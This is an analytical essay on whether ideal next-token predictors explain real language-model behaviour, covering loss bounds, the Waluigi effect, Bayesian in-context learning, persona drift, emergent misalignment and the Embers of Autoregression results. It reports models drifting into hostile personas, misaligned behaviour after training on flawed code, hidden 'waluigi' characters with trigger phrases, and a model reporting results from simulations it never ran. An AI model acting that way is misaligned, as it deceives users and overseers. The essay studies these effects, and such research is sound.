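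Sometimes there is no limit system. As a sphere grows, its ratio of surface area to volume approaches zero, but there is no infinitely large sphere, because its points would have to be infinitely far from its centre, and no such points exist. In other cases the limit system exists but lacks a property that the finite systems have. Every finite chain of weights joined by springs conserves energy, but in the mathematics of an infinite chain the weights can start moving by themselves.

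All of this can happen with language models. If the length of a text is fixed and the excess loss of a series of models falls towards zero, the probability that a model's text has some property, such as containing an illegal chess move, approaches the perfect predictor's probability, as in the capsule example. But if the models write forever, and each has a small, constant chance of an illegal move at every turn, say one in a hundred for the first model, one in a thousand for the next, and so on, then every model in the series will eventually make an illegal move, although a perfect predictor of error-free games never will.

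A perfect goal-seeker may not exist for some goals. For example, an account might pay £50 if you withdraw on day 2, £90 on day 10 and £99 on day 100, with the payoff rising a little each day towards £100 but never reaching it. More patient agents do better, but no day is the best day to withdraw, so no agent can take the best action.

### How near is near enough

For texts of a fixed length, we can work out how close a model must be. Give a perfect predictor and a real model the same opening and let each write T more tokens. The probability that a model gives to a whole text is the product of its probabilities for the tokens. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so the excess losses on the tokens add up. If the real model's average excess loss is ε nats per token, the total is

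K = Tε.

Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, then limits how differently the two can behave. Let A be any property that you could check by reading the finished text, such as "the program runs" or "the birthday is wrong". If P(A) is the probability that the perfect predictor's text has this property, and Q(A) is the probability for the real model's text, then

|P(A) − Q(A)| ≤ √(K/2).

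The shop closes at five 80% of the time, so a model that predicts 70/30 has an excess loss of 0.026 nats. By the inequality, the model's probability for any event is off by at most 0.113. Its probability for "five" is off by 0.10, which is close to the bound.

It gets much weaker over longer texts. With an excess loss of 0.25 nats per token, which is what the formula from Hoffmann and colleagues gives for their 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, the bound for one token is already 0.35. After eight tokens it reaches 1. Two probabilities can't differ by more than 1 anyway, so from then on the bound is empty, and eight tokens is about half a sentence. (The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, which is better for large totals, never quite reaches 1, but it is no more useful in practice.)

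Suppose we want every probability to be within 0.1 of the ideal's over 1,000 tokens, roughly a page and a half of text. We need √(K/2) = 0.1, so K must be 0.02 and ε must be 0.00002, about 12,500 times smaller than 0.25.

Taken literally, Hoffmann and colleagues' formula implies that a model would need more than 10²² parameters and 10²⁷ tokens of training text if limited size and limited data each contributed half of that excess loss. That is over a hundred billion times as many parameters as Chinchilla has. The formula shouldn't be trusted that far out, but it gives an idea of the distance.

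Even 0.00002 wouldn't guarantee good behaviour on unusual prompts, because it is an average over ordinary text.

### How firm is the figure of 0.25?

The excess loss depends on an estimate of the floor, which nobody can measure directly. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 240 of Hoffmann and colleagues' data points from the colours in a published chart, refitted the same formula, and found that the published constants fitted the data poorly. The original optimisation had stopped too early, as Hoffmann's team confirmed, and rounding one exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28 had made the fit worse.

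| Constants | Floor (nats) | Chinchilla's excess loss | Longest text with a bound below 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, as published | 1.69 | 0.25 | 8 tokens |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, unrounded | 1.69 | 0.23 | 8 tokens |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.82 | 0.16 | 12 tokens |

The published formula and the re-fit give nearly the same total loss for Chinchilla, 1.94 and 1.97 nats, but different estimates of how much of that loss is unavoidable.

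Other checks suggest that the floor is uncertain by more than this. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) found that Hoffmann and colleagues' parameter counts were ambiguous by up to 15%, but that the choice of count barely changed the constants. When they raised or lowered every model's parameter count by a fixed number, the floor ranged from 1.57 to 1.90. That range is 0.33 wide, which is more than the total excess loss in any row of the table.

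Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, looked for other curves that fit the data at least as well as the one the standard procedure returns. Across four published sets of training runs, these curves' estimates of the computation needed to reach a target loss differed by factors of 14 to 146. Part of the spread arises because the standard procedure doesn't find the best fit. But on synthetic data, even two fits within 1% of the best one differed by a factor of about 75.

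The choice of estimate matters less here, because the bound fails under all of them. Even if the floor were as high as 1.90, Chinchilla's excess loss would be about 0.05, and the bound would be uninformative after about 40 tokens. The bound also fails for larger models. For a model with ten times Chinchilla's parameters and training text, the excess loss is 0.12 with the published constants and 0.07 with the re-fit, so the bound would last for about 16 tokens in the first case and 29 in the second.

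### Why an empty bound doesn't prove a difference

Pinsker's inequality gives an upper bound on the difference that a given total excess loss could cause. The actual difference may be much smaller and depends on which property of the text you care about.

Suppose a text mentions 100 shops. Each has an 80% chance of closing at five, but the real model always predicts 70%. The total excess loss is 2.6 nats, which is too large for the bound to rule anything out. The two models do differ greatly on whether more than 75 of the shops close at five. The probability is 87% under the perfect predictor and 11% under the real model. But the probabilities that the first shop closes at five are still 80% and 70%, however many shops follow.

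In other cases, the real model matches the ideal on the behaviour you care about, even though its loss is higher. Imagine a set of arithmetic worksheets, each with a pupil's name at the top and a sum below. The worksheets always come in the same order, which the ideal predictor knows, while the real model gives each of the 30 pupils an equal chance. Its excess loss is 3.4 nats on every name, so after a single worksheet the bound no longer rules anything out. But if the real model predicts the sums perfectly, it gets as many of them right as the ideal does.

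Most of a model's excess loss could be like this. Ward A, commenting on Yudkowsky's post, pointed out that the loss counts every token equally, while people care about only a few of them. In "It was a rainy day in Nairobi, the capital of", we care whether the model knows the country, but the loss gives just as much weight to predicting "rainy".

A model can also fail often when its average loss is close to the ideal's. Suppose a program is 1,000 tokens long and the perfect predictor always gets it right. The real model matches it on every token but one, where it gives the correct token a probability of 50%. A wrong token there breaks the program, so half of the real model's programs don't run. Its excess loss is 0.69 nats in total, or 0.0007 per token, which is hundreds of times lower than Chinchilla's.

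## Does a prediction made for the ideal survive limited memory?

In *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, Nardo also predicted that a well-behaved chatbot will turn into its opposite if the conversation goes on long enough. The argument fails for a predictor with unlimited memory, but a repaired version works for a model that can look back only a fixed number of tokens. In a simple case, we can calculate how long the change should take.

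### The Waluigi effect

Nardo's theory builds on Janus's simulator view. At any point in a text, many characters could be speaking, and the model gives each one a weight, the probability that this character is the speaker. Its prediction for the next token is the weighted average of what the characters would write. After each token, the model applies Bayes' rule by multiplying each character's weight by the probability that this character would have written the token, then rescaling the weights to add up to 1.

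Suppose a prompt describes Bob, a chatbot that hates croissants. The description fits both a character who really hates them, which Nardo calls a luigi, and one who only pretends to, which Nardo calls a waluigi. The names come from the Nintendo hero Luigi and his villainous counterpart. Stories that state a rule early often break it later, and once a prompt has specified a character's traits, reversing them takes very little extra information.

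If Bob praises a croissant, the luigi's weight drops to almost nothing, because someone who really hates croissants wouldn't do that. But nothing Bob says can lower the waluigi's weight that much, because the waluigi is only pretending to hate them. Nardo concluded that the model would eventually become the waluigi and stay that way. Microsoft's Bing chatbot seemed to fit this prediction in early 2023, when some of its conversations turned rude and Nardo hadn't seen any turn polite again.

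Commenters soon objected that every polite answer is also evidence for the polite character. In their example, one character always writes A, the other writes A or B with equal probability, and each starts with a weight of one half. Every A halves the odds on the second character, so its weight falls to 1/3 after one A, 1/5 after two and 1/1025 after ten. The chance of a B at each step is half that weight, and it shrinks so fast that the probability of B ever appearing is only 1/2, the probability that the second character was writing from the start.

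More generally, someone who updates by Bayes' rule and forgets nothing can't expect their beliefs to move in a particular direction on average. Before the first token, the weight on the second character, the waluigi, is 1/2. There is a 1/4 chance of a B, which raises the weight to 1, and a 3/4 chance of an A, which lowers it to 1/3. The rare large increase and the frequent small decrease cancel, so the average weight is still 1/2.

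### What a limited window changes

Real models can't accumulate evidence forever. With a context window of 10 tokens, the model never sees more than ten As, so the second character's weight never falls below 1/1025, however many As have gone by. The chance of a B is therefore at least 1/2050 at every token, and a B is certain to appear eventually. Once the window is full of As, it takes 2,050 tokens on average. (Counting from the very first token, the average is about 1,030, because about half the time a B turns up within the first ten tokens.)

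Nardo conceded in the comments that the original argument had been sloppy, and that the drift towards the waluigi depends on the finite window.

Even if a B is certain to appear eventually, the change it causes may not be permanent. The commenter who proposed the 10-token window also assumed that the second character would write only Bs after its first one. If it keeps choosing at random instead, it will write ten As in a row after about 2,046 tokens on average. The last B will then have left the window, and the second character's weight will be back to 1/1025. In the long run, the model would spend about half its time with a B in the window and half without. The model gets stuck only if the window is limited and the second character doesn't go back to writing As. Nardo also acknowledged that a model could get stuck in other ways first, such as repeating one word forever.

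A character who slips half the time isn't much of a pretender. Suppose the second character writes B only 1% of the time, so that each A is very weak evidence against it. If k is the window's length and ε is the rate of slips, the average wait, starting from a window full of As, is

(1/ε) × (1 + (1 − ε)^−k).

| Window (tokens) | Rate of slips | Lowest weight of the second character | Average wait for a B (tokens) |
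|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 0.1% | 2,050 |
| 20 | 50% | 0.0001% | 2.1 million |
| 100 | 1% | 27% | 370 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.004% | 2.3 million |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 27% | 3,700 |

The models in the third and fourth rows have the same characters and starting weights and differ only in memory length. A window ten times as long makes the wait over 6,000 times as long. Nardo didn't mention memory length in the original argument.

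A longer window rules out characters who slip often, but a character who slips about once per window can still go undetected, as the last row shows. With even starting weights, the average wait is shortest, at about 3.6 windows, when the character slips slightly more than once per window.

The chance that a B ever appears is 1 with a finite window, however long, but 1/2 with unlimited memory. Norton describes this kind of gap between a limit and a limit system. Over a text of fixed length, the gap closes as the window grows. Within the first 1,000 tokens, a B appears 69% of the time with a 10-token window and barely more than 50% of the time with a 20-token one.

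Post-training also changes the calculation. Nardo argued that it would spare the waluigis because they behave well while being graded. Another commenter replied that training penalises every visible slip and so weakens all waluigis, especially those that slip often. Both arguments imply that the survivors slip very rarely. By the formula, the wait is always more than 2/ε, so a character who slips once in ten million tokens would take over 20 million tokens to appear, even in a model with almost no memory. One reply suggested that each waluigi left after training would have a particular trigger phrase. That prediction concerns the content of the conversation rather than its length.

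### Do models weigh evidence this way?

All of this assumes that a model updates its weights by Bayes' rule. Xie and colleagues proved in 2022 that an ideal predictor does something equivalent if its training text comes from a mixture of simple random processes. But *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) points out that the proof needs assumptions, such as that the text lets a reader distinguish the processes, and doesn't cover arbitrary prompts.

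Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested whether models' predictions drift when they shouldn't. They showed each model 50 flips of a coin that landed heads 30%, 50% or 70% of the time, and had it continue the list many times. Someone estimating the bias of a fixed coin learns nothing from flips they made up, so the average prediction should not change. They compared the models with a Bayesian calculation put through the same procedure.

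When the models added 25 flips, most stayed within the expected range, with GPT-4 the main exception. Failures became more common when they added 100. In a second test, which didn't include GPT-4, models saw 100 numbers drawn from a bell curve and added 50 more. Every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both failed a third test, on invented records of patients' symptoms and diagnoses.

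Falck and colleagues deliberately kept the runs short. A model with a 1% chance of going off track at each step has a 63% chance of doing so within 100 steps, and the test would then fail for an uninteresting reason. Unfortunately, Nardo's prediction is specifically about long runs.

In the coin test, GPT-4, the strongest model, was further from the Bayesian ideal than GPT-3.5, which was further from it than the largest GPT-3. Falck and colleagues suggest that post-training may be the reason.

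They concluded that learning from a prompt isn't Bayesian. I think this is too strong an objection to the theory of characters. The test assumes the model treats the list as flips of one unchanging coin. Lists in real text often change partway through, so a perfect predictor of text might not make that assumption and could fail the test too. The result does show that a standard textbook calculation is a poor guide to what these models predict.

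In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) tested models on a coin whose bias changed. It landed heads 75% of the time for 50 flips, then 25% of the time for the next 50. Counting every flip equally would give a final estimate of about 50%. A rule in which older flips gradually count for less fitted the models' predictions much better. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports a similar result for a series of 1,000 numbers centred on 300 that suddenly switched to 700. The model's average prediction soon moved to the new centre, though the spread of its predictions took longer to settle.

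This sort of discounting gives a model a shorter memory than its context window. Suppose each new token reduced the strength of all earlier evidence by 10%. An endless run of As would then count for only 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 As at full strength. The second character's weight would never fall below 1/1025, even with a window of 100,000 tokens. Nobody has shown that models discount evidence about characters at this rate, but the example shows why the window's advertised length can't be used directly in the formula.

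The strength of each update matters just as much. In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) showed seven open-weight models (3 to 70 billion parameters) 100 coin flips, one at a time in a conversation. After each flip they compared the model's prediction with the exact Bayesian answer, which is 0.745 after 75 heads in 100 flips. Smaller models tended to stay too close to 0.5, while larger ones often went too far towards 0 or 1.

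In the 10-token example, the perfect updater takes 2,050 tokens on average to change. A model that treated each A as half the evidence it really is would never give the second character a weight below 1/33, and would take 66 tokens on average. A model that counted each A twice would take 2.1 million. So we can't say whether a real model will change sooner or later than the ideal without knowing whether it underestimates or overestimates the evidence.

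Gupta and colleagues compared models from 70 million to 12 billion parameters and found that size made little difference, though the largest did slightly worse overall. They used base models and put all the flips in one prompt. Samanta and colleagues used chat models in a conversation and found that the format alone visibly changed the smaller models' answers.

### Reasoning changes the answer

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, tested newer models on a harder problem. They invented worlds with eight classes of protein and six possible experiments, and gave the models every probability needed to work out which class a sample belonged to. Models that answered directly ended up giving the right class a probability more than 30 percentage points lower than an exact Bayesian would. When the models could write out their reasoning first, they came close to the exact answer,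 and Google's open-weight Gemma-4-31B matched it.

In a harder version, no formula gives the probabilities, so the solver has to simulate them. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised that it needed to simulate but reported results from simulations it had never run. When it could run code, it wrote a proper simulation, and its results matched the Bayesian reference.

This shows that a model can carry out Bayes' rule when someone has listed the hypotheses and their probabilities. It doesn't show that the model weighs unstated characters by the same rule when it predicts each token. In *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that models with 7 or 8 billion parameters changed their predictions when a simple rule stopped fitting the data, but didn't change their decisions about whether to consider a richer set of rules.

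Filbry and colleagues also asked for the probabilities of related future events, such as a film scoring at least 90% or at least 95% on a review site. When they asked in separate conversations, a model's answers contradicted each other in more than half of the 30 scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule they tested. When they asked within one conversation, where the model could see its earlier answers, this fell to 10% of scenarios for Gemini and one in 30 for Gemma.

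### Do well-behaved characters give way?

A more direct test is whether characters shift as the theory predicts. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) treats each example in a prompt as evidence for some persona. Suppose the starting odds of a persona are 1 to 1,000 and each example doubles them. The persona's probability is still only 3% after five examples, but it is 51% after ten and 97% after fifteen. So behaviour should barely change for a while and then change suddenly. The study found this pattern in five sets of personas. Steering, or directly altering the model's internal activations, moved the sudden change earlier or later, as if it had altered the starting odds. This is the best evidence for the theory so far, because the results could easily have been different.

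Wrong answers provide another test, because a good predictor should predict more wrong sums in a text that is already full of them. The blogger Robert_AIZI called this an incorrectness cascade. In a first test, GPT-4 had to complete a new equation after reading up to 1,024 false ones, such as 8 + 2 = 5. After a thousand false sums and no true ones, a perfect predictor would almost certainly predict another false one. GPT-4's error rate never exceeded 38%, presumably because post-training had pushed it towards correct answers.

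A larger set of tests followed, but the first version, *Research Report: Incorrectness Cascades*, had a bug that significantly changed the results, so its numbers are unusable. The replacement, *Research Report: Incorrectness Cascades (Corrected)*, cites an earlier finding by Burns, Ye and colleagues that false answers in a prompt don't make most models less accurate. It also describes an even simpler toy model than the one above, which remembers a single token, either typical or unusual. If the model moves from typical to unusual text 1% of the time and never moves back, it will end up stuck in unusual text. If it moves back 10% of the time, it will spend only about 9% of its time there. Whether a cascade is permanent therefore depends on the chance of recovery as well as the chance of the first mistake.

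Real chatbots drift from their intended personality and sometimes recover. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites a finding that Llama 2 70B drifted significantly within eight rounds of talking to itself. *The Assistant Axis* found drift most often in conversations about philosophy and therapy, while coding conversations stayed stable. In writing tasks, models sometimes moved back towards the Assistant, which shouldn't happen if the change goes only one way.

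*ContextEcho* (2026) did find drift in coding, in much longer sessions. It tested 23 models from ten organisations. Some drifted almost at once, others after tens of steps, and one hardly at all. Neither a model's family nor its level of reasoning was enough to predict how much it drifted. One reminder of the intended role largely reversed the drift.

The same study also measured drift across compactions, in which software replaces the older part of a long session with a summary to free up space. The average change in the drift score across 169 compactions was −0.03, too small to matter by the standard the study had set in advance. If old evidence were holding the model in a particular character, removing it should have had some effect. This is only weak evidence against Nardo's account, because a summary can preserve the signs of a character and the models were reading sessions that a different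 model had produced.

These studies show models moving away from their usual manner, but none shows a model settling into the opposite of its intended character, which would be a much stronger result.

### Emergent misalignment and the persona selection view

Training can change a model's character as well. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) further trained a chat model on examples in which the assistant wrote code with security flaws without mentioning the flaws. The model then behaved badly on subjects unrelated to code. The effect largely disappeared when the users in the examples had a legitimate reason to want flawed code, such as teaching.

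The theory of characters explains this. Suppose a careless programmer's code has a security flaw 10% of the time and a malicious programmer's 90% of the time. Ten flawed pieces in a row then favour the malicious one by 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion to one. Even if the malicious character started a million times less likely than the careless one, it would now be over 3,000 times more likely. A malicious person is presumably malicious about other things too, so the bad behaviour spreads. But if the request is for teaching material, a decent programmer would write the same code, so the examples aren't evidence of malice.

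The change is partly reversible. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) uses a score that rises with misalignment. Models averaged 0.04 before narrow training, 0.38 after narrow training on code, and 0.67 after narrow training on trivia. Later training to undo the damage lowered the scores to 0.22 and 0.15.

The persona selection model, proposed by Marks and colleagues, is the most developed version of this explanation. Based on it, they recommend measures such as adding stories about good AIs to the training text, so that there are better characters to select.

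The argument has a gap because the calculation above treats further training as if it were evidence in a text. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* notes that a model can make Bayesian predictions from its prompt even if its training isn't a Bayesian update of its parameters. The numbers above illustrate the idea, but we can't use them to predict how many flawed pieces of code a particular model would need. Marks and colleagues say they are unsure how complete their account is, and list its dependence on model size and training among the things still to study.

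### The same model, split differently

The explanation of emergent misalignment came after the result. If the model had kept writing flawed code but otherwise behaved well, the same theory could have explained that too, with training selecting a careless programmer or someone writing a security textbook. It is hard to think of a result that the theory couldn't explain with a suitable choice of characters.

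In the comments on *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, Nardo recognised the underlying problem. There are many ways to split a model's predictions into characters, and if nothing determines which split to use, the theory is ill-defined, arbitrary or trivial.

The first two tokens of the A/B example show why. With the two original characters at even weights, the probability of AA is 62.5%, and AB, BA and BB have 12.5% each. We could also describe the same model as four characters who each always write one of these texts, with weights of 62.5%, 12.5%, 12.5% and 12.5%, or as a single character who writes AA 62.5% of the time. All three descriptions give the same probability for every token, so we can't determine which is right from any amount of the model's output. But in the first, a character who can write B may have written only As so far. In the second, each character can write only one text,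 and in the third, there is no other character for the model to switch to.

The wait of 2,050 tokens still holds despite this objection because it follows from the 1/2050 probability of a B after ten As, whichever character is supposed to be writing. The objection does defeat any claim about how much of a model is "really" a waluigi.

Other versions of the theory have the same problem. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) formalizes the Waluigi effect but assumes that the set of characters is already known. *A Case for Model Persona Research* defines personas loosely, as collections of tendencies that go together. This helps a little, since it implies that training one tendency should shift the others, and we could check in advance which ones go together in ordinary text.

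Making a forecast requires fixing the characters, their starting weights and the strength of each update before looking at the results. The work on sudden shifts between personas comes closest, because once the personas are chosen, its equations give how the curve should move when steering changes the starting odds. Researchers still have to measure those quantities separately for each model.

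## Can the training task tell us where weaker models will fail?

A theory of characters can fit almost any finding if its author can choose the characters after seeing the result. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) applies Bayes' rule with less room for choice. It treats the possible answers to a question as the hypotheses, and the starting weight of each is its probability as ordinary text, which a separate language model can estimate. The paper predicted that models would do worse when the right answer is unlikely text, even on a task as mechanical as reversing a list. The title refers to the traces that next-token prediction, also called autoregression, leaves in a model's behaviour on other tasks.

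### Starting from the problem a system had to solve

The method comes from cognitive science. In 1982 the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which we can study an information-processing system: the problem it solves and the ideal solution, the algorithm that approximates this solution, and the physical parts that carry out the algorithm. In 1990 the psychologist John Anderson set out rational analysis, a method for studying the first of these levels. You describe a system's goal, environment and computational limits, work out what behaviour would best serve the goal, and compare this with what the system does.

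Biologists reason similarly. Clark's nutcrackers bury thousands of seeds and dig them up months later, while their relatives, scrub jays, depend much less on buried seeds. From this alone you would expect nutcrackers to have better spatial memory, and a 1989 experiment found that they do.

McCoy and colleagues described a language model's goal as next-token prediction, its environment as internet text, and its limits as those of the transformer. They expected models to have trouble when people use them for anything other than next-token prediction, just as a spine that evolved for walking on four legs gives people back pain. Most tests of models use tasks that people find hard, so they are unlikely to reveal weaknesses that people don't have. For example, few people writing a test of cipher decoding would think to check whether "owl" is harder to decode than "own".

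The analysis leaves out post-training on the grounds that next-token training takes much longer. It also makes little use of the limits. Its only assumption about the architecture is that a neural network learns statistics imperfectly.

### Why an unlikely answer is harder

Suppose a model has to decode a message. By Bayes' rule,

P(answer | message) ∝ P(message | answer) × P(answer).

The first factor on the right measures how well an answer fits the coded message. The second, the prior, is how probable the answer is as text before considering the message.

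Suppose the right answer has a prior of 1 in a million and a plausible wrong one has a prior of 1 in a thousand. Before the model reads the message, the odds are 1,000 to 1 in favour of the wrong answer. If its reading of the message favours the right answer by 100 to 1, the wrong answer is still ahead by 10 to 1, and a model that samples from these probabilities will be wrong about 91% of the time. If its reading favours the right answer by 100,000 to 1, the right answer is ahead by 100 to 1, and the model will be right about 99% of the time.

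A perfect reader would not show this effect, because only one answer fits the message and every other answer has zero probability, however common it is as text. (A perfect predictor would still copy the mistakes of whoever wrote the decoded version.) The theory therefore predicts errors that only imperfect models make, and how these errors should change as models improve.

| Evidence for the right answer | Accuracy if the right answer is 1,000 times rarer than its rival | Accuracy if the two are equally common | Gap |
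|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 0.1% | 50% | 50 points |
| 100 to 1 | 9% | 99% | 90 points |
| 1,000 to 1 | 50% | 99.9% | 50 points |
| 100,000 to 1 | 99% | 99.999% | 1 point |

With only two candidates, a model that can't read the message still gets half of the common answers right. A real cipher has a huge number of possible answers, so such a model would get almost all of them wrong and the gap would be close to zero. The gap should therefore grow as models start to succeed at a task, and shrink only once they read the input very well.

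McCoy and colleagues claim only that a system trained on this problem should behave roughly as if it calculated these two factors, not that it actually calculates them.

The same formula led to two further predictions. A model has had less practice with rare tasks, so it should interpret their inputs less well and be less accurate. Rare inputs should also lower accuracy, but less often, because neural networks usually handle new inputs that resemble familiar ones.

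### Eleven tasks

To vary the probability of the answer, McCoy and colleagues took 100 sentences from a news site, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" They made a second set by swapping in unlikely words of the same length ("Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?") and a third by shuffling the words of the second ("Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?"). They also compared common and rare versions of the same task. In Pig Latin, for example, you move a word's opening consonants to the end and add "ay", but people use different endings for words that start with a vowel, and some are much more common online.

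They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks. Some of GPT-4's results were:

| Task | Likelier case | Accuracy | Less likely case | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a cipher | Ordinary sentence | 51% | Shuffled words | 13% |
| Reverse a list of words | Ordinary sentence | 97% | Shuffled words | 53% |
| Swap each "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it | Ordinary sentence | 83% | Shuffled words | 2% |
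| Translate into Pig Latin | Commonest variant | 42% | Rare variant | 23% |
| Join letters from a list of words | First letters | 76% | Second letters | 3% |
| Sort words | Alphabetical order | 80% | Reverse order | 32% |

Sorting numbers served as a control. Web text mentions alphabetical order about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order, but it mentions ascending and descending order about equally often. GPT-4 scored 82% on ascending lists and 80% on descending ones. These similar scores suggest that reverse order is not in itself harder for a language model.

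The cipher in the table moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, which people do online to hide spoilers. GPT-4 also did well on shifts of 1 (82%) and 3 (76%), which often appear in explanations of ciphers, but it scored 2% on a shift of 2, which anyone who can decode the other two could also decode.

Encoding with a shift of 13 is the same operation as decoding, because shifting a letter by 13 twice returns the original letter. But only decoding produces English, while encoding produces gibberish. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the ordinary sentences correctly and encoded only 21% correctly.

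The theory also predicts which wrong answers a model will give, which is a much sharper test than a difference in accuracy. McCoy and colleagues changed one word in each ordinary sentence to a similar but unlikely one, so that one right answer ended with "a bridge of their owl". Both models produced the ordinary sentence more often than the right one. On a shift of 10, which GPT-4 could hardly decode, it sometimes returned famous lines such as "To be or not to be". This follows from the formula, because only the prior is left as the evidence shrinks towards nothing.

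Some results didn't fit predictions based on the training task. GPT-4 did better on cipher shifts of 1 and 3 than on 13, even though 13 is by far the most common in the web text that McCoy and colleagues counted. When decoding a shift of 2, it sometimes wrote "decryption" where the answer was "decision", although "decryption" is the rarer word. A prior that took account of the instructions, which mention decoding, would explain this, but McCoy and colleagues estimated the probability of the sentence alone. Both models also did better on a simple calculation when the prompt opened with an extra sentence telling them only to return an answer based on an input.

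As expected, rare inputs had a weak or inconsistent effect on most tasks. The exception was birthdays, which a model can know only by memorising them. GPT-4 gave the correct birthday for 99% of the most frequently mentioned public figures and 23% of the least mentioned.

### Stronger models

The journal version, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), added Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0, and most of the effects held up. Gemini 1.0 decoded no ciphers, so it showed no effect there, and two smaller models, OLMo and Llama 2, scored 0% on most tasks. These results are at the bottom end of the curve, where a model is too weak for the probability of the answer to matter.

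OpenAI's o1 was a better test, because its developers had trained it by reinforcement learning to reason step by step before answering. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) ran the preview version on part of the original suite. The effect of task frequency shrank greatly. o1 joined the second letters of words, which GPT-4 could barely do, almost as accurately as the first letters (99.9% against 100%). But both versions of the task may have been too easy to show a difference. When the researchers made sorting harder by starting every word with the letter "i", o1 again did better on alphabetical than on reverse order. It also did worse on a rare cipher than on the common one when the hidden sentence was unlikely.

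The answer's probability still had a large effect. On the common cipher, o1 got 92% of the most likely sentences right and 47% of the least likely. The gap was 45 points for o1, the stronger model, and 38 for GPT-4. This is less surprising than it may seem, because GPT-4 got only half of the easy cases right, which left o1 a lot of room to improve on them.

The Bayes formula gives a rough forecast. Better evidence should multiply the odds of a right answer by the same factor whether that answer is common or rare. On ordinary sentences, the odds went from about 1 to 1 with GPT-4 (51%) to 11.5 to 1 with o1 (92%), a factor of 11. Applying that factor to GPT-4's 13% on shuffled sentences gives 62%, but o1 scored 47%, so the forecast was 15 points too high on the harder cases. That isn't strong evidence against the formula, because it describes one question with one rival answer and these scores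 are averages over many sentences.

Tests on newer models measure related effects with different tasks. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) gave models new planning problems, both as written and with every meaningful name replaced by a meaningless one, which keeps the logic but makes the text unfamiliar. GPT-3.5 had solved none of the problems with meaningful names. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of 360, and the best conventional planning program solved 234. Replacing the names lowered Gemini's score, but it stayed competitive with the best programs, so unfamiliar names still affect the model but no longer decide whether it can plan.

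*How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) found a similar drop on probability puzzles. Models were almost perfect on famous problems in their usual wording and significantly worse when the same problems were set in a different story. They averaged 96% on standard exercises and 59% on counterintuitive ones, many of which need only elementary methods.

Familiarity doesn't always help, though. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (2026) tested whether models could judge the results of policy studies, and reports no detectable link between how often researchers had cited a study and how often models got it right (p = 0.84). In one very widely cited experiment, fining parents for collecting children late from daycare increased lateness, and models got this result right only 39% of the time. Step-by-step reasoning helped, but much less when the true result was counterintuitive. These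 findings count against the idea that models do well on whatever they have read about most, but they fit the Bayes argument quite well, since the intuitive answer is the one with the high prior.

### Were the predictions made in advance?

McCoy and colleagues published the derivation and the first experiments together, so outsiders can't check which came first. They also knew of related findings, such as other researchers' 2022 result that models do arithmetic better with numbers that are common in their training text. But the predictions follow from the formula, and several were specific enough that an experiment could contradict them. One was that there would be no difference between ascending and descending order.

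The o1 test was different because the theory was published a year before anyone outside OpenAI could use the model. The theory correctly predicted the direction of both effects but did not predict their sizes. McCoy and colleagues also suggested that training for reasoning might remove the effects, or that earlier training on next-token prediction might preserve them, so the theory could have been consistent with the effects disappearing too.

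The theory is also hard to refute because it only makes comparisons. McCoy and colleagues claim that some questions are harder than others for language models, and they explicitly don't claim that any are impossible. If a model gets everything right in both conditions, they don't count this against the theory, and one can always look for a harder version where the gap returns, as they did with sorting. This is reasonable as science, but it doesn't much help someone who wants to know whether next year's model will sort a list correctly.

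A task on which models make many mistakes, but not where the theory predicts them, would count against the theory. Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found such a task in *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*. They asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro to copy strings of two symbols, such as 0 and 1. In one experiment, they repeated a short block until the string was 1,000 symbols long, then flipped some symbols at random. Strings with more intact repeats are more predictable, so they should be easier to copy if probable outputs are easier, but they were harder for all three models and every block length tested.

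Wen and colleagues blame the way transformers keep track of position. On their account, a model copies the 500th symbol by looking for an earlier passage that resembles what it has just written and copying whatever came next, rather than by finding the 500th place. In 011001100111, the sequence 011 is followed by 0 twice and by 1 once, so a model that goes by the last three symbols can't tell which to write. When they trained their own models with a scheme that gives each token a row and a column, small ones copied perfectly at up to 1,000 times the training length. This points to a limit of the architecture. Such limits belong in Anderson's list, but the original analysis barely used them.

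### Rival explanations

Tokenisation may make letter puzzles harder overall, but it can't easily explain why "own" is easier than "owl". GPT-4 processes text as tokens rather than letters, so it may lack information about the letters it has to shift. But when McCoy and colleagues asked both models to spell 1,000 single-token words, both scored over 99%. The replacement words in their sentences also had the same number of letters and tokens as the originals, and the shuffled sentences contained the same words in a different order.

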